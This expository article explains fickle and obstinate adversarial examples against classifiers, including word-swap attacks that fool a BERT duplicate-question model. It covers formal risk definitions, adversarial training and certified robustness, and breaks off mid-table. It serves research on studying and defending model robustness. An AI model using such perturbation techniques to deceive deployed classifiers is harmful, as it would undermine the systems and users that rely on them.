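# Fickle and obstinate adversarial examples: two ways to attack a classifier

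## What fickle and obstinate adversarial examples are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, one classifier might label a photograph "panda" or "gibbon", while another might label a pair of questions "duplicate" or "not duplicate". The classifier's output is its prediction, and the input's true label is the class it actually belongs to. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make the prediction differ from the true label.

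An attacker usually starts with an input the classifier gets right and changes it slightly. If the prediction changes but the true label doesn't, the result is a *fickle* adversarial example. In an *obstinate* one, the true label changes and the classifier keeps its original prediction. The names come from *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), a paper on language classifiers, though both kinds of error were known earlier. Most research has dealt with fickle examples. Obstinate examples matter partly because the standard defenses against fickle ones seem to make classifiers more vulnerable to them, at least in some of the settings researchers have tested.

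### A digit and a pair of questions

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey image of 784 pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts with an MNIST image of a 3 and changes 20 of its pixels, under 3% of the image, so that it shows a 5. Classifiers that have learned to ignore small changes still output 3, even though the changed pixels are the ones that distinguish a 3 from a 5.

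Fickle adversarial examples are more famous than obstinate ones. For example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

In text, both kinds of adversarial example can be made from the same input. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. One pair was "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?", and BERT gave "duplicate" a probability of 92.2%. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question produced a fickle example: the prediction flipped to "non-duplicate", with a probability of 92.3%. Replacing "difference" with "sameness"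 produced an obstinate example: the first question now meant the opposite of the second, but the prediction stayed at "duplicate" and its probability rose to 97.6%.

Both edits are debatable. A "digitized system" is perhaps not quite what the asker had in mind, and hardly anybody asks for the "sameness" of two things. This matters because whether an example is fickle, obstinate or not an error at all depends on its true label, which somebody has to supply.

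### Where the true label comes from

For an image in a dataset, a person has usually recorded the label already. Nobody has done so for an image that an attacker made a second ago. Papers therefore assume a *labelling oracle*, meaning whatever fixes the true label of any input at all: a panel of people, a mathematical formula, a program. Chen and colleagues used word lists as a stand-in. They assumed that swapping in a synonym keeps the label and that swapping in an antonym changes it, and they concede that both assumptions sometimes fail. (Their own example is "the whole race of human kind", where "competition" is a synonym of "race" and ruins the sentence.)

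The classifier's prediction on an input *x* is *f*(*x*), and the oracle's label is *O*(*x*). The attacker starts with an *x* where *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) and alters it to produce *x′*.

- Fickle: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*).
- Obstinate: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), while *O*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

In both cases the classifier's output is wrong, meaning *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*). For obstinate examples, Tramèr and colleagues also require the new true label to be a real class, so scribbling over a 3 until it is no longer a digit doesn't count.

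The two definitions don't cover every possible error. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the classifier predicts 8, the true label and the prediction have both changed, but the prediction is still wrong. This can only happen with three or more classes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same error can be obstinate or fickle, depending on the starting image. For example, an image that people read as a 5 and the classifier labels 3 is obstinate if the attacker made it from a correctly classified 3, and fickle if the attacker made it from a correctly classified 5. The distinction is therefore meaningful only when the attacker must stay close to the starting image. Without such a limit, Tramèr and colleagues note, obstinate attacks become trivial. To attack a 3, the attacker could pick any unaltered 8 that the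 classifier mistakes for a 3 and call it a heavily edited version of the original.

### How much change counts as small

The limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make by some chosen measure of distance. Three distances are common for images. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

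Which of two changes to an image is smaller can depend on the distance used to measure them. For example, an image might have four dark pixels, each with brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening one pixel to 0.9 is a change of 1 in ℓ0, 0.8 in ℓ2 and 0.8 in ℓ∞. Brightening all four to 0.4 is a change of 4 in ℓ0, 0.6 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel with the distances between MNIST digits of different classes. The noise had an ℓ2 size of 4.8 and left a 4 readable as a 4, but one 4 and one 9 in the dataset were only 2.83 apart. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the harmless noise would therefore also let an attacker turn that 4 into that 9. Tramèr and colleagues call this *distance-oracle misalignment*, meaning that some change that alters the true label is smaller, by the chosen distance, than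 another change that preserves it.

Goodfellow preferred ℓ∞, which puts these cases in the right order. The noise measures 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits, again a 4 and a 9, measures 0.76. But the image halfway between those two digits is only 0.38 away from each, so a classifier that held its prediction constant within 0.4 of both would have to label the halfway image as both a 4 and a 9. Researchers do use a budget of 0.4 on MNIST.

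### How a broad idea became a narrow one

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images with changes that the eye can barely detect. They expected a good classifier to withstand such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". This claim is hard to dispute when the changes are imperceptible.

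Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper who says he coined the term, later argued for a much wider meaning. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker intentionally designs to make a model produce an incorrect output. This definition covers both fickle and obstinate examples, and it doesn't require a small change or even a starting image. Goodfellow counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material", because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model.

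Researchers kept using a narrow definition anyway, mostly because the broad one needs an oracle to label every attacked input, and people label images slowly. Instead, they copy the label from the nearest image that already has one. Goodfellow and colleagues described this in 2014 as replacing the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Under the resulting definition, an attack succeeds if the altered input lies within ε of the original and the prediction changes. Researchers who use this definition assume, without checking, that the true label hasn't changed.

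An evaluation that counts every image within ε of a 3 as a 3 can't detect errors on obstinate examples within that distance. If a 3 is redrawn as a 5 within ε, a classifier that still outputs 3 is marked correct.

Goodfellow called the small-change setting a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from real attacks. He also thought it was a misconception that the changes should be imperceptible. He wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the copied labels would cover as much of the space of images as possible. That goal is reasonable, but it is easy to get wrong when nobody checks where the class starts to change.

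The narrow definition is still the usual one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the most intuitive and widely accepted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with it. The broad definition is also still in use. *SoK* (2024) defines an adversarial example by an incorrect answer alone, with a "ground-truth function" as the oracle.

### Defences and scores

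The copied labels also go into training. *Adversarial training* means attacking the classifier while it learns and training it on the attacked inputs with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

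*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss that training is meant to reduce, θ stands for the classifier's internal parameters and *y* is the original label. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this attack made an ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, the figure was 17.9%. Each training step teaches the classifier to give a nearby image the original label, such as 3. This makes the classifier less fickle if the image still shows a 3, but teaches it an obstinate error if the image has become a 5.

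*Certified robustness* replaces trial attacks with a proof that the prediction stays the same under every change within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with such a certificate. For at least 87% of test images, the classifier provably outputs the original label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The proof is sound, but it covers only *f*, not *O*, and people read some images within the certified range as different digits.

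Two scores recur in this literature. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the classifier still predicts the original label under every allowed change. *Attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified inputs for which a particular attack finds an adversarial example. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and a fickle attack then flips 45 of those 90, the attack success rate is 50% and robust accuracy is at most 45%. Robust accuracy may well be lower, since a better attack might flip more images. A certificate gives a lower bound on it. An obstinate attack also has a success rate, but it succeeds when the label changes and the prediction does not. A low success rate for one kind of attack does not imply a low rate for the other.

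### The names

Earlier papers used several pairs of names, and not always for the same things. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, contrasted image classifiers that are "overly sensitive" with reading systems that are "overly stable". Their attack adds a distracting sentence to a passage. In one case, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. The added sentence mentioned a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. By Chen and colleagues' definition this is a fickle example, because the output changed while the correct answer stayed the same. Jia and Liang attributed the error to overstability, because the system failed to detect that the added sentence was about something else. Both descriptions are fair, so the older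 names don't reliably separate fickle examples from obstinate ones.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tied the two terms more closely to whether the output should change. They tested dialogue systems with "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases, and "Should-Change" edits, such as turning "install" into "uninstall". A system is over-stable if, for example, it brings coffee in response to both "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee".

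Image researchers developed their own terms. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues described *perturbation-based* and *invariance-based* adversarial examples, with no limit on the size of the change. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), studied invariance-based examples made with small changes and called for more precise definitions. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced "perturbation" with "sensitivity", an improvement because an obstinate example is also a perturbed input.

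Chen and colleagues list these older names and say they chose new ones to avoid "confusions associated with these names". They don't say what the confusions are. One likely confusion is that "stable" and "invariant" usually describe virtues in a classifier. "Fickle" and "obstinate" both sound like faults, and it is easy to remember which is which. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) took up "obstinate" the following year. Chen and colleagues still use the old vocabulary in the paper that introduces the new names, where they describe synonym attacks, which are fickle, as targeting a model's "weakness of being invariant".

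## Formal definitions of adversarial error and what each one counts

Theorists usually define adversarial examples without separating fickle from obstinate ones. They compare the classifier's prediction on the altered input with some reference, and an attack succeeds if the two differ. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three such references in use. The choice of reference determines whether an obstinate example counts as an error. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that some results seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions.

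### Three things to compare a prediction with

In the notation used so far, with *f* for the classifier, *O* for the oracle and *x′* for the altered input, the three definitions that Diochnos and colleagues compare are:

- **Prediction change**: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The new prediction differs from the old one.
- **Corrupted instance**: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*). The new prediction differs from the true label of the original input.
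- **Error region**: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*). The new prediction differs from the true label of the altered input.

The error region is the set of all inputs the classifier gets wrong. An attack under the last definition succeeds by moving *x* into this region.

Each definition has its own *risk*, which is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one successful alteration within distance *r*. For the error region, this is

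Risk(*r*) = Pr[ some *x′* within *r* of *x* has *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*) ]

and the other two risks replace only the final condition. At *r* = 0, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the ordinary error rate. The prediction-change risk is zero there, because an unaltered input can't change its prediction. Diochnos and colleagues also define a *robustness* for each version: the average distance an attacker has to move an input before the attack succeeds.

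The three definitions are equivalent when two assumptions hold. *Initial correctness* means that the classifier labels the original input correctly, so *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*). This makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent. *Truth proximity* means that no allowed alteration changes the true label, so *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*). This makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent.

An evaluator can easily ensure initial correctness by discarding misclassified inputs before attacking. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that without this requirement, a network that always gives the same wrong answer passes the prediction-change test. Liu derives how prediction change and corrupted instance relate when accuracy is imperfect. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on a share *A* of inputs and, independently, keeps its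 prediction on a share *S* of them after an alteration. Its new prediction matches the original label if it was right and did not change, or was wrong and changed, which has probability *AS* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *S*). With *A* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.8, this is 0.74. If accuracy is below 50%, making the predictions more stable lowers this probability.

Truth proximity is the harder assumption, and it fails for the MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) say in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the assumption approximately holds for small perturbations, and that for accurate classifiers the three definitions "tend to be nearly equivalent". That seems right for changes nobody can see, but it doesn't follow for every perturbation budget.

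Papers often switch definitions within a sentence or two. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes adversarial examples as inputs perturbed "to induce an incorrect prediction", which sounds like the error-region definition. But its formula is *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, where *y* is the original label, which is the corrupted-instance definition. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also switches, from "classified wrongly" to a comparison with the original label.

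Corrupted instance is the right definition for some tasks. It treats *x′* as a damaged copy of *x* and the label of *x* as the thing to recover. If a camera blurs a number plate so that an 8 looks like a 3, the police still want the 8. But if an attacker redraws a 3 as a 5, the result is a picture of a 5 rather than a damaged picture of a 3, and a digit reader should label it a 5.

### Which cases count as errors

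Suppose the original image is a 3 and the classifier labels it correctly. The table lists what can happen after an alteration and whether each definition counts it as an error.

| True label of the altered image | New prediction | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same (3) | Same (3) | No | No | No | Correct |
| Same (3) | Changed (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fickle example |
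| Changed (5) | Same (3) | No | No | Yes | Obstinate example |
| Changed (5) | Changed (5) | Yes | Yes | No | Correct change |
| Changed (5) | Changed (8) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong, but neither fickle nor obstinate |

The columns for prediction change and corrupted instance are identical because the classifier was correct on the original input. Both definitions miss the obstinate example and count the correct change in prediction as a failure.

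A perfect classifier, one where *f* and *O* are the same function, has zero error-region risk at every distance because it makes no errors. But its risk under the other two definitions can be large, as Diochnos and colleagues note, because its predictions change whenever the correct label does.

All three definitions count the last row, but prediction change and corrupted instance do so only because 8 differs from 3, and they would have objected to the correct answer 5 as well. (Suggala and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which *f*(*x′*) must differ from both *O*(*x*) and *O*(*x′*). It counts this row and the fickle one.)

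The table leaves out images that show no digit. Tramèr and colleagues let the oracle return a "garbage class", written ⊥, for inputs that nobody could label, but their classifier must always output a digit. Read literally, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*) is then true of every meaningless scribble, whatever the classifier outputs. They avoid this by requiring the classifier's output to match the oracle's only where the oracle assigns a real class. The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions count an error on a scribble if the prediction moves from 3 to 5 but not if it stays at 3, although neither answer is right.

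*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires an adversarial perturbation to keep the true label and leave the input inside the domain that the classifier is meant to handle. The true labelling function therefore has no adversarial perturbations, as one would want. But the definition also excludes obstinate examples, because their perturbations change the true label.

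A definition that doesn't count obstinate examples can make a classifier look far more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues show this with *monotone conjunctions*, rules that take a string of random bits and output 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the classifier's list has those 5 plus 15 unnecessary ones. The classifier is wrong on only about 3% of inputs. To change its prediction, an attacker usually has to switch on every listed bit that is 0, which is about 10 of the 20. (The exact average for a list of *k* bits is *k*/2 + 2⁻ᵏ.) To cause an error, the attacker usually only has to switch on whichever of the 5 true bits are 0, which is about 2.5 on average. The true label then becomes 1, while the classifier still outputs 0. These are obstinate examples, and a robustness score based on prediction change doesn't count them. FIND-S, a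 standard learning algorithm, produces overlong lists like this for many true rules.

### Exact and constant in the ball

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares the error-region and corrupted-instance risks under more descriptive names. The *ball* of radius ρ around *x* is the set of all inputs within distance ρ of *x*.

- **Exact-in-the-ball risk** is the probability that some *z* in the ball has *f*(*z*) ≠ *O*(*z*). This is the error-region risk.
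- **Constant-in-the-ball risk** is the probability that some *z* in the ball has *f*(*z*) ≠ *O*(*x*). This is the corrupted-instance risk. To avoid it, the classifier must be right at *x* and give the same answer everywhere in the ball.

Their strongest example uses *parity*. The inputs are strings of bits, and the true label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the true label, so even the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the maximum, at any radius of 1 or more.

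A classifier that always outputs "even" has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the true function. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calculates its risk as 1/2 when all inputs are equally likely, because it is right half the time and its output never changes. The ranking reverses for exact-in-the-ball risk, which is 0 for the true function and 1 for the constant classifier, which is always wrong either at *x* or one flip away.

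Parity is an extreme case because few real labels change with every flip of a relevant bit. But Gourdeau proves a similar result for the checklists. With a list of *k* bits and a radius of 1, the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of (*k* + 1)/2ᵏ, while a function that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1/2ᵏ. For *k* = 3, the risks are 1/2 and 1/8.

The same thing happens on a number line. Suppose the true label is "positive" for numbers from 0 upwards and "negative" below 0. The test point is 1 and the radius is 1.5, so the ball runs from −0.5 to 2.5. The true function is correct throughout the ball, so it passes the exact-in-the-ball test. It fails the constant-in-the-ball test because it outputs "negative" at −0.5, which differs from the label of the test point. A function that always outputs "positive" passes the constant-in-the-ball test but fails the exact-in-the-ball test, because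 it is wrong from −0.5 up to, but not including, 0. Each point in that range is an obstinate example made from the test point.

With a radius of 0.9, the ball would stop at 0.1 and both functions would pass both tests. The tests can disagree only when the ball crosses the true boundary. If we keep the radius at 1.5 and add a second, equally likely test point at −1, the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 and the "positive" function has a risk of 1/2, the same as for parity.

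As the radius grows, the two risks favour different classifiers. Once the balls around the data join into one connected region, no classifier can have zero constant-in-the-ball risk unless the true label is the same throughout. When each ball covers the whole space, the classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk always outputs the most common label. The true function has zero exact-in-the-ball risk at every radius, and it is the only function with zero risk when each ball covers the whole space.

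*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends choosing the risk to fit the problem. Constant-in-the-ball may be appropriate if a wide margin separates the classes, while exact-in-the-ball may suit problems where much of the data lies near the boundary. Gourdeau gives photographs of boats and dogs as an example of well-separated classes, and MNIST as a doubtful case, because a 3 can easily become an 8.

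Another option is to let the radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, propose that a classifier should keep its prediction constant around *x* only as far as the best possible classifier would. In the number-line example, this means a distance of 1 around the point 1, but only 0.2 around the point 0.2. The best classifier is then not penalized for being right. Nobody can compute this radius without the best classifier, so they instead measure the distance from each training point to the nearest one with a different label and use at most half of it, which keeps balls with different labels from overlapping. This is better than using one radius for all images, but it depends on which images are in the dataset. If changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, that 5 isn't in MNIST, and the nearest 5 that is may be much further away.

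Exact-in-the-ball risk has its own drawback, because it requires correct answers on inputs unlike anything in the data. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a dataset in which the first two bits are always equal. The true label is one of those bits, but a learner cannot tell which from any amount of data. A learner that picks the wrong bit makes no mistakes on the data, but it errs if either bit is flipped. Flipping the bit that determines the label produces an obstinate example, and flipping the other produces a fickle one. Whatever the learner does, its exact-in-the-ball risk averages at least 1/2 over the two possible rules. With a more general version of this argument, they prove that no non-trivial class of functions can be learned efficiently in this sense if the data may follow any distribution. They still prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition, and respond by making assumptions about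 the distribution.

### The same error from two starting points

The error-region condition doesn't mention the original input, whereas "fickle" and "obstinate" depend on it. Jacobsen and colleagues express this by writing the same altered input *x\** in two ways:

*x\** = *x*₁ + Δ₁, with *f*(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x*₁) and *O*(*x\**) = *O*(*x*₁)

*x\** = *x*₂ + Δ₂, with *f*(*x\**) = *f*(*x*₂) and *O*(*x\**) ≠ *O*(*x*₂)

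Relative to *x*₁ the example is fickle, and relative to *x*₂ it is obstinate. They call the difference a "change of reference".

Suppose the true boundary on the number line is again at 0, but a classifier puts its boundary at −1. It then answers "positive" between −1 and 0, where the truth is "negative". An attacker can reach the error at −0.5 by moving 1.5 from either −2 or 1, both of which the classifier gets right. Starting from −2 produces a fickle example, and starting from 1 produces an obstinate one. Without a budget limiting how far the attacker can move, any error can be produced as either kind of example, as long as the classifier gets at least one input right in each of the two classes involved.

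A budget restricts the starting points but can still allow both kinds of adversarial example. With a budget of 0.8, the attacker can reach −0.5 from either −1.2 or 0.3. So it is better to use "fickle" and "obstinate" to describe a pair of inputs. A budget small enough for truth proximity to hold excludes every obstinate pair. Tramèr and colleagues note that the two kinds of failure are then well separated, with obstinate examples existing only at larger distances.

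Prediction change is also ambiguous because its condition, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*), stays the same if *x* and *x′* swap places. It shows only that the classifier's boundary runs between them. *Get Global Guarantees* raises the question of whether the original input should count as an adversarial example for its neighbour, but keeps the usual definition. Initial correctness requires the classifier to be right on *x*, but only truth proximity guarantees that it is wrong on *x′*.

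### Differences in wording

The papers that introduced the two kinds of example define them in slightly different ways, and the differences affect the unusual cases.

Jacobsen and colleagues define a perturbation-based example as one where the prediction changes and the new prediction is wrong. Their formal definition doesn't require the true label to stay the same, although their explanation of it does, so the formal definition includes a 3 that is turned into a 5 and classified as an 8. For an invariance-based example, they require the true label to change while the network's output stays fixed. That output can be the predicted class, the full set of class scores, or the activity of a hidden layer. Requiring the scores or hidden activity to stay fixed is a much stronger condition than requiring the same predicted class. They don't require the original prediction to be correct. If the classifier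 labels a 3 as a 5 and someone then turns the image into a real 5 without changing the output, the example meets the definition even though the classifier is now correct.

Tramèr and colleagues close this gap by starting from a correctly classified input, and they add the perturbation budget ε. However, their definition of a sensitivity-based example requires only that the prediction change within ε. They assume that the true label stays the same but don't make this a condition, because they want to show what happens when the standard definition's assumption fails. As a result, if a perturbation within ε turns a real 3 into a real 5 and the classifier correctly changes its prediction, the new image formally counts as a sensitivity-based adversarial example.

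Chen and colleagues include the true label in both definitions and require the classifier to start out correct. This is the cleanest version, and it matches the definitions used here. They replace the radius with a different set of allowed sentences for each attack. In their experiments, a fickle attack may swap every word for a synonym, while an obstinate attack may swap only one word for an antonym, so one can't compare the two attacks by size as one can with pixels. Including the true label in the definitions also doesn't mean that anyone has checked it.

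### The case for the narrower definitions

The best argument for the narrower definitions is that they need no new labels. Prediction change needs none, and corrupted instance needs only those already in the dataset. Wang and colleagues call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" and use corrupted instance instead, as does Liu for the same reason.

Searching for fickle errors takes much less work than searching for obstinate ones. A typical attack looks for the alteration that most increases the classifier's loss on the original label, which a computer can do using only the classifier and that label. An attack that takes 100 steps on each of MNIST's 10,000 test images produces a million altered images. To search for obstinate errors in the same way, an attacker would need to know the true label of the altered image at every step.

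Even so, the narrower definitions aren't always easy to compute. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if inputs are real numbers, each ball contains infinitely many points, and it is unclear how to evaluate either risk in general. Properties of the classifier, such as a limit on how fast its output changes, can help, and certified defences rely on them. Evaluating exact-in-the-ball risk would require knowing something similar about the true labels.

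Diochnos and colleagues suggest keeping the definition of adversarial error separate from the method of estimating it. An adversarial error is then always an ordinary error, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*), and the other two conditions are ways to approximate it when *O*(*x′*) is unknown. This seems the most sensible reading of the narrower definitions. Researchers can keep using them, but have to support the claim of truth proximity for their particular task, distance and budget. Supporting that claim takes far fewer labels than computing the error-region risk, and a single altered image within ε that people read as a different digit can refute it.

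## Mathematical arguments for a tradeoff between the two errors

The easiest way to eliminate fickle errors is to give every input the same answer. Jacobsen and colleagues use this constant classifier as the extreme case in their 2019 paper. A digit reader that outputs 3 for every image has no fickle adversarial examples, because nothing an attacker does can change its prediction. But an attacker can turn any 3 into a 5, an 8 or any other digit and the output will still be 3, so it is also as obstinate as a classifier can be. (On images of the other nine digits, it is wrong before anyone alters anything.)

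Anyone who checks the accuracy of a classifier that is right about a tenth of the time will notice the problem, so a tradeoff between the two errors matters more for accurate classifiers. They don't always face one. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a change to the input, and its smallest is the least. A large maximum makes fickle errors likely, and a minimum near zero makes obstinate errors likely. The two values can vary independently. For example, a matrix can stretch one direction by 100 and another by 0, which makes both errors likely. Any tradeoff must therefore have another source, which Tramèr and colleagues identify as the way researchers measure distance.

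### What a single radius does

A distance is *aligned* with the labelling oracle if, for every input *x*, all inputs with the same true label as *x* are closer to it than any input with a different one. A single exception makes the distance misaligned. Tramèr and colleagues also define the size of the smallest change that gives *x* a different real class:

ε\*(*x*) = min { ‖Δ‖ : *O*(*x* + Δ) is a real class other than *O*(*x*) }

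Suppose *x* is an image of a 3. The nearest image of a different digit is a 5 at distance 2, so ε\*(*x*) = 2. Another image of a 3 is farther away, at distance 3, so the distance is misaligned. Now suppose someone trains a classifier so that it outputs 3 for everything within some radius of *x*.

- **Radius 1.9.** The ball contains neither of the other images. It contains no obstinate examples, but the training doesn't constrain the prediction at distance 3. The classifier may label that image an 8, which would be a fickle error, or it may get it right.
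- **Radius 2.5.** The ball now contains the 5, so the classifier labels it a 3. This is an obstinate error. The image at distance 3 is still unconstrained, so the classifier may make a fickle error as well.
- **Radius 3.** The classifier is right about the distant 3 and wrong about the nearby 5.

(Tramèr and colleagues count a radius of exactly 2 as safe, but a ball that includes its own edge already contains the 5.)

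Robustness within a small radius only allows a fickle error, while robustness within a large one guarantees an obstinate error. A classifier can avoid both by labelling the distant image a 3 and the nearby one a 5, as the oracle does. That classifier fails a robustness test at radius 3, and passing the test at radius 1.9 doesn't guarantee that a classifier labels the images this way.

The guarantee applies only to inputs on which the classifier passes the test. Suppose a classifier is robustly accurate on 90% of inputs at some radius, and 40% of inputs lie within that radius of another class. Then at least 30% of all inputs meet both conditions, and each of them has an obstinate example.

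### An aligned distance would already solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, which could avoid the dilemma, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

First, suppose we have an aligned distance for digits. We store one image of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest stored one. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is closer than the other nine stored images, so the label is right. The same holds for every digit, so ten labelled images and the distance make a perfect classifier.

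In the other direction, we can use a perfect classifier to define an aligned distance. The distance between two images is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. However, this distance is useless for measuring how much an image has changed.

The lemma rules out a shortcut, but alignment is a very strict requirement. On a number line where the true label changes at 0, ordinary distance is misaligned because 0.1 is closer to −0.1, which has a different label, than to 1, which has the same one. Yet classifying these numbers is trivial. Misalignment alone is therefore a poor guide to how many errors to expect, which depends on the radius and on how close the inputs lie to a change of label.

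### A classifier that ignores ten dimensions

Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a nearly perfect classifier that makes both kinds of error. The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin. An ideal classifier would measure each point's distance from the origin and compare it with 1.15. Their classifier computes this distance from the first 490 coordinates and ignores the last 10.

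Ignoring these coordinates makes little difference for random points. They contribute 2% of the squared length on average, so the classifier measures a length of about 0.99 for a typical inner point and 1.29 for a typical outer one. Jacobsen and colleagues set the threshold halfway between the largest inner measurement and the smallest outer measurement in the training data. Accuracy on test data is close to 100%. I use a threshold of 1.13 in the calculations below.

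To produce a fickle example, the attacker starts with a point on the outer sphere. They shrink its first 490 coordinates until the measured length is just under 1.13, and enlarge the other 10 to bring the real length back to 1.3. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the prediction changes to "inner". This moves a typical point a distance of about 0.48.

To produce an obstinate example, the attacker starts at a point on the inner sphere, keeps the first 490 coordinates fixed and enlarges the other 10 until the point's real length is 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier still measures its length as 0.99 and predicts "inner". The point has moved a distance of about 0.70.

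The classifier never measures a point on the inner sphere as more than 1. Fickle attacks on inner points therefore fail, because the point stays on the inner sphere and its prediction can't change to "outer". Obstinate attacks on outer points also fail, because the classifier correctly changes its prediction when the point moves to the inner sphere. Someone who tried only fickle attacks on inner points would find nothing wrong with the classifier.

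The example is a good reason to run both attacks, but it doesn't demonstrate a tradeoff. Both attacks end at points on the outer sphere that the classifier labels "inner". Using all 500 coordinates would fix both problems. Even lowering the threshold to 1.01 would help, because a typical fickle attack would then need a move of 0.69 instead of 0.48, and the obstinate attack would still need 0.70.

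### Features that are too robust

A large radius can force a classifier to be wrong about some inputs without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the dataset may not contain those inputs. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large collection of such images might not include the altered 3s that people read as 5s.

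A classifier can then score well by using what they call an *overly robust feature*, which predicts the label within the dataset and is hard for an attacker to change, but doesn't determine the true label. They suggest the number of pixels brighter than one half as an example. This number is presumably weak evidence of whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4.

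They make the argument precise with an artificial task. A hidden variable *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees *d* + 2 features:

- *x*₁ = *z*/2
- *x*₂ = *z* with probability (1 + 1/*k*)/2, and −*z* otherwise
- *x*₃ to *x*ₙ, where *n* = *d* + 2, are independent normal variables with mean *z*/√*d* and variance *k*

The true label is the sign of *x*₁. The number *k* controls how noisy the other features are. In the real world, *k* might be 100, so *x*₂ matches *z* only 50.5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues assume that people who assemble a dataset remove unusual inputs, which lowers *k* to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, *x*₂ matches *z* with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%.

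One classifier outputs the sign of *x*₁, and another outputs the sign of *x*₂. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius *r* can shift every feature by up to *r*. Since *x*₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, a shift of more than 0.5 can reverse its sign, and the true label changes with it. But *x*₂ is 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.99 can't reverse its sign.

| Score | Sign of *x*₁ | Sign of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
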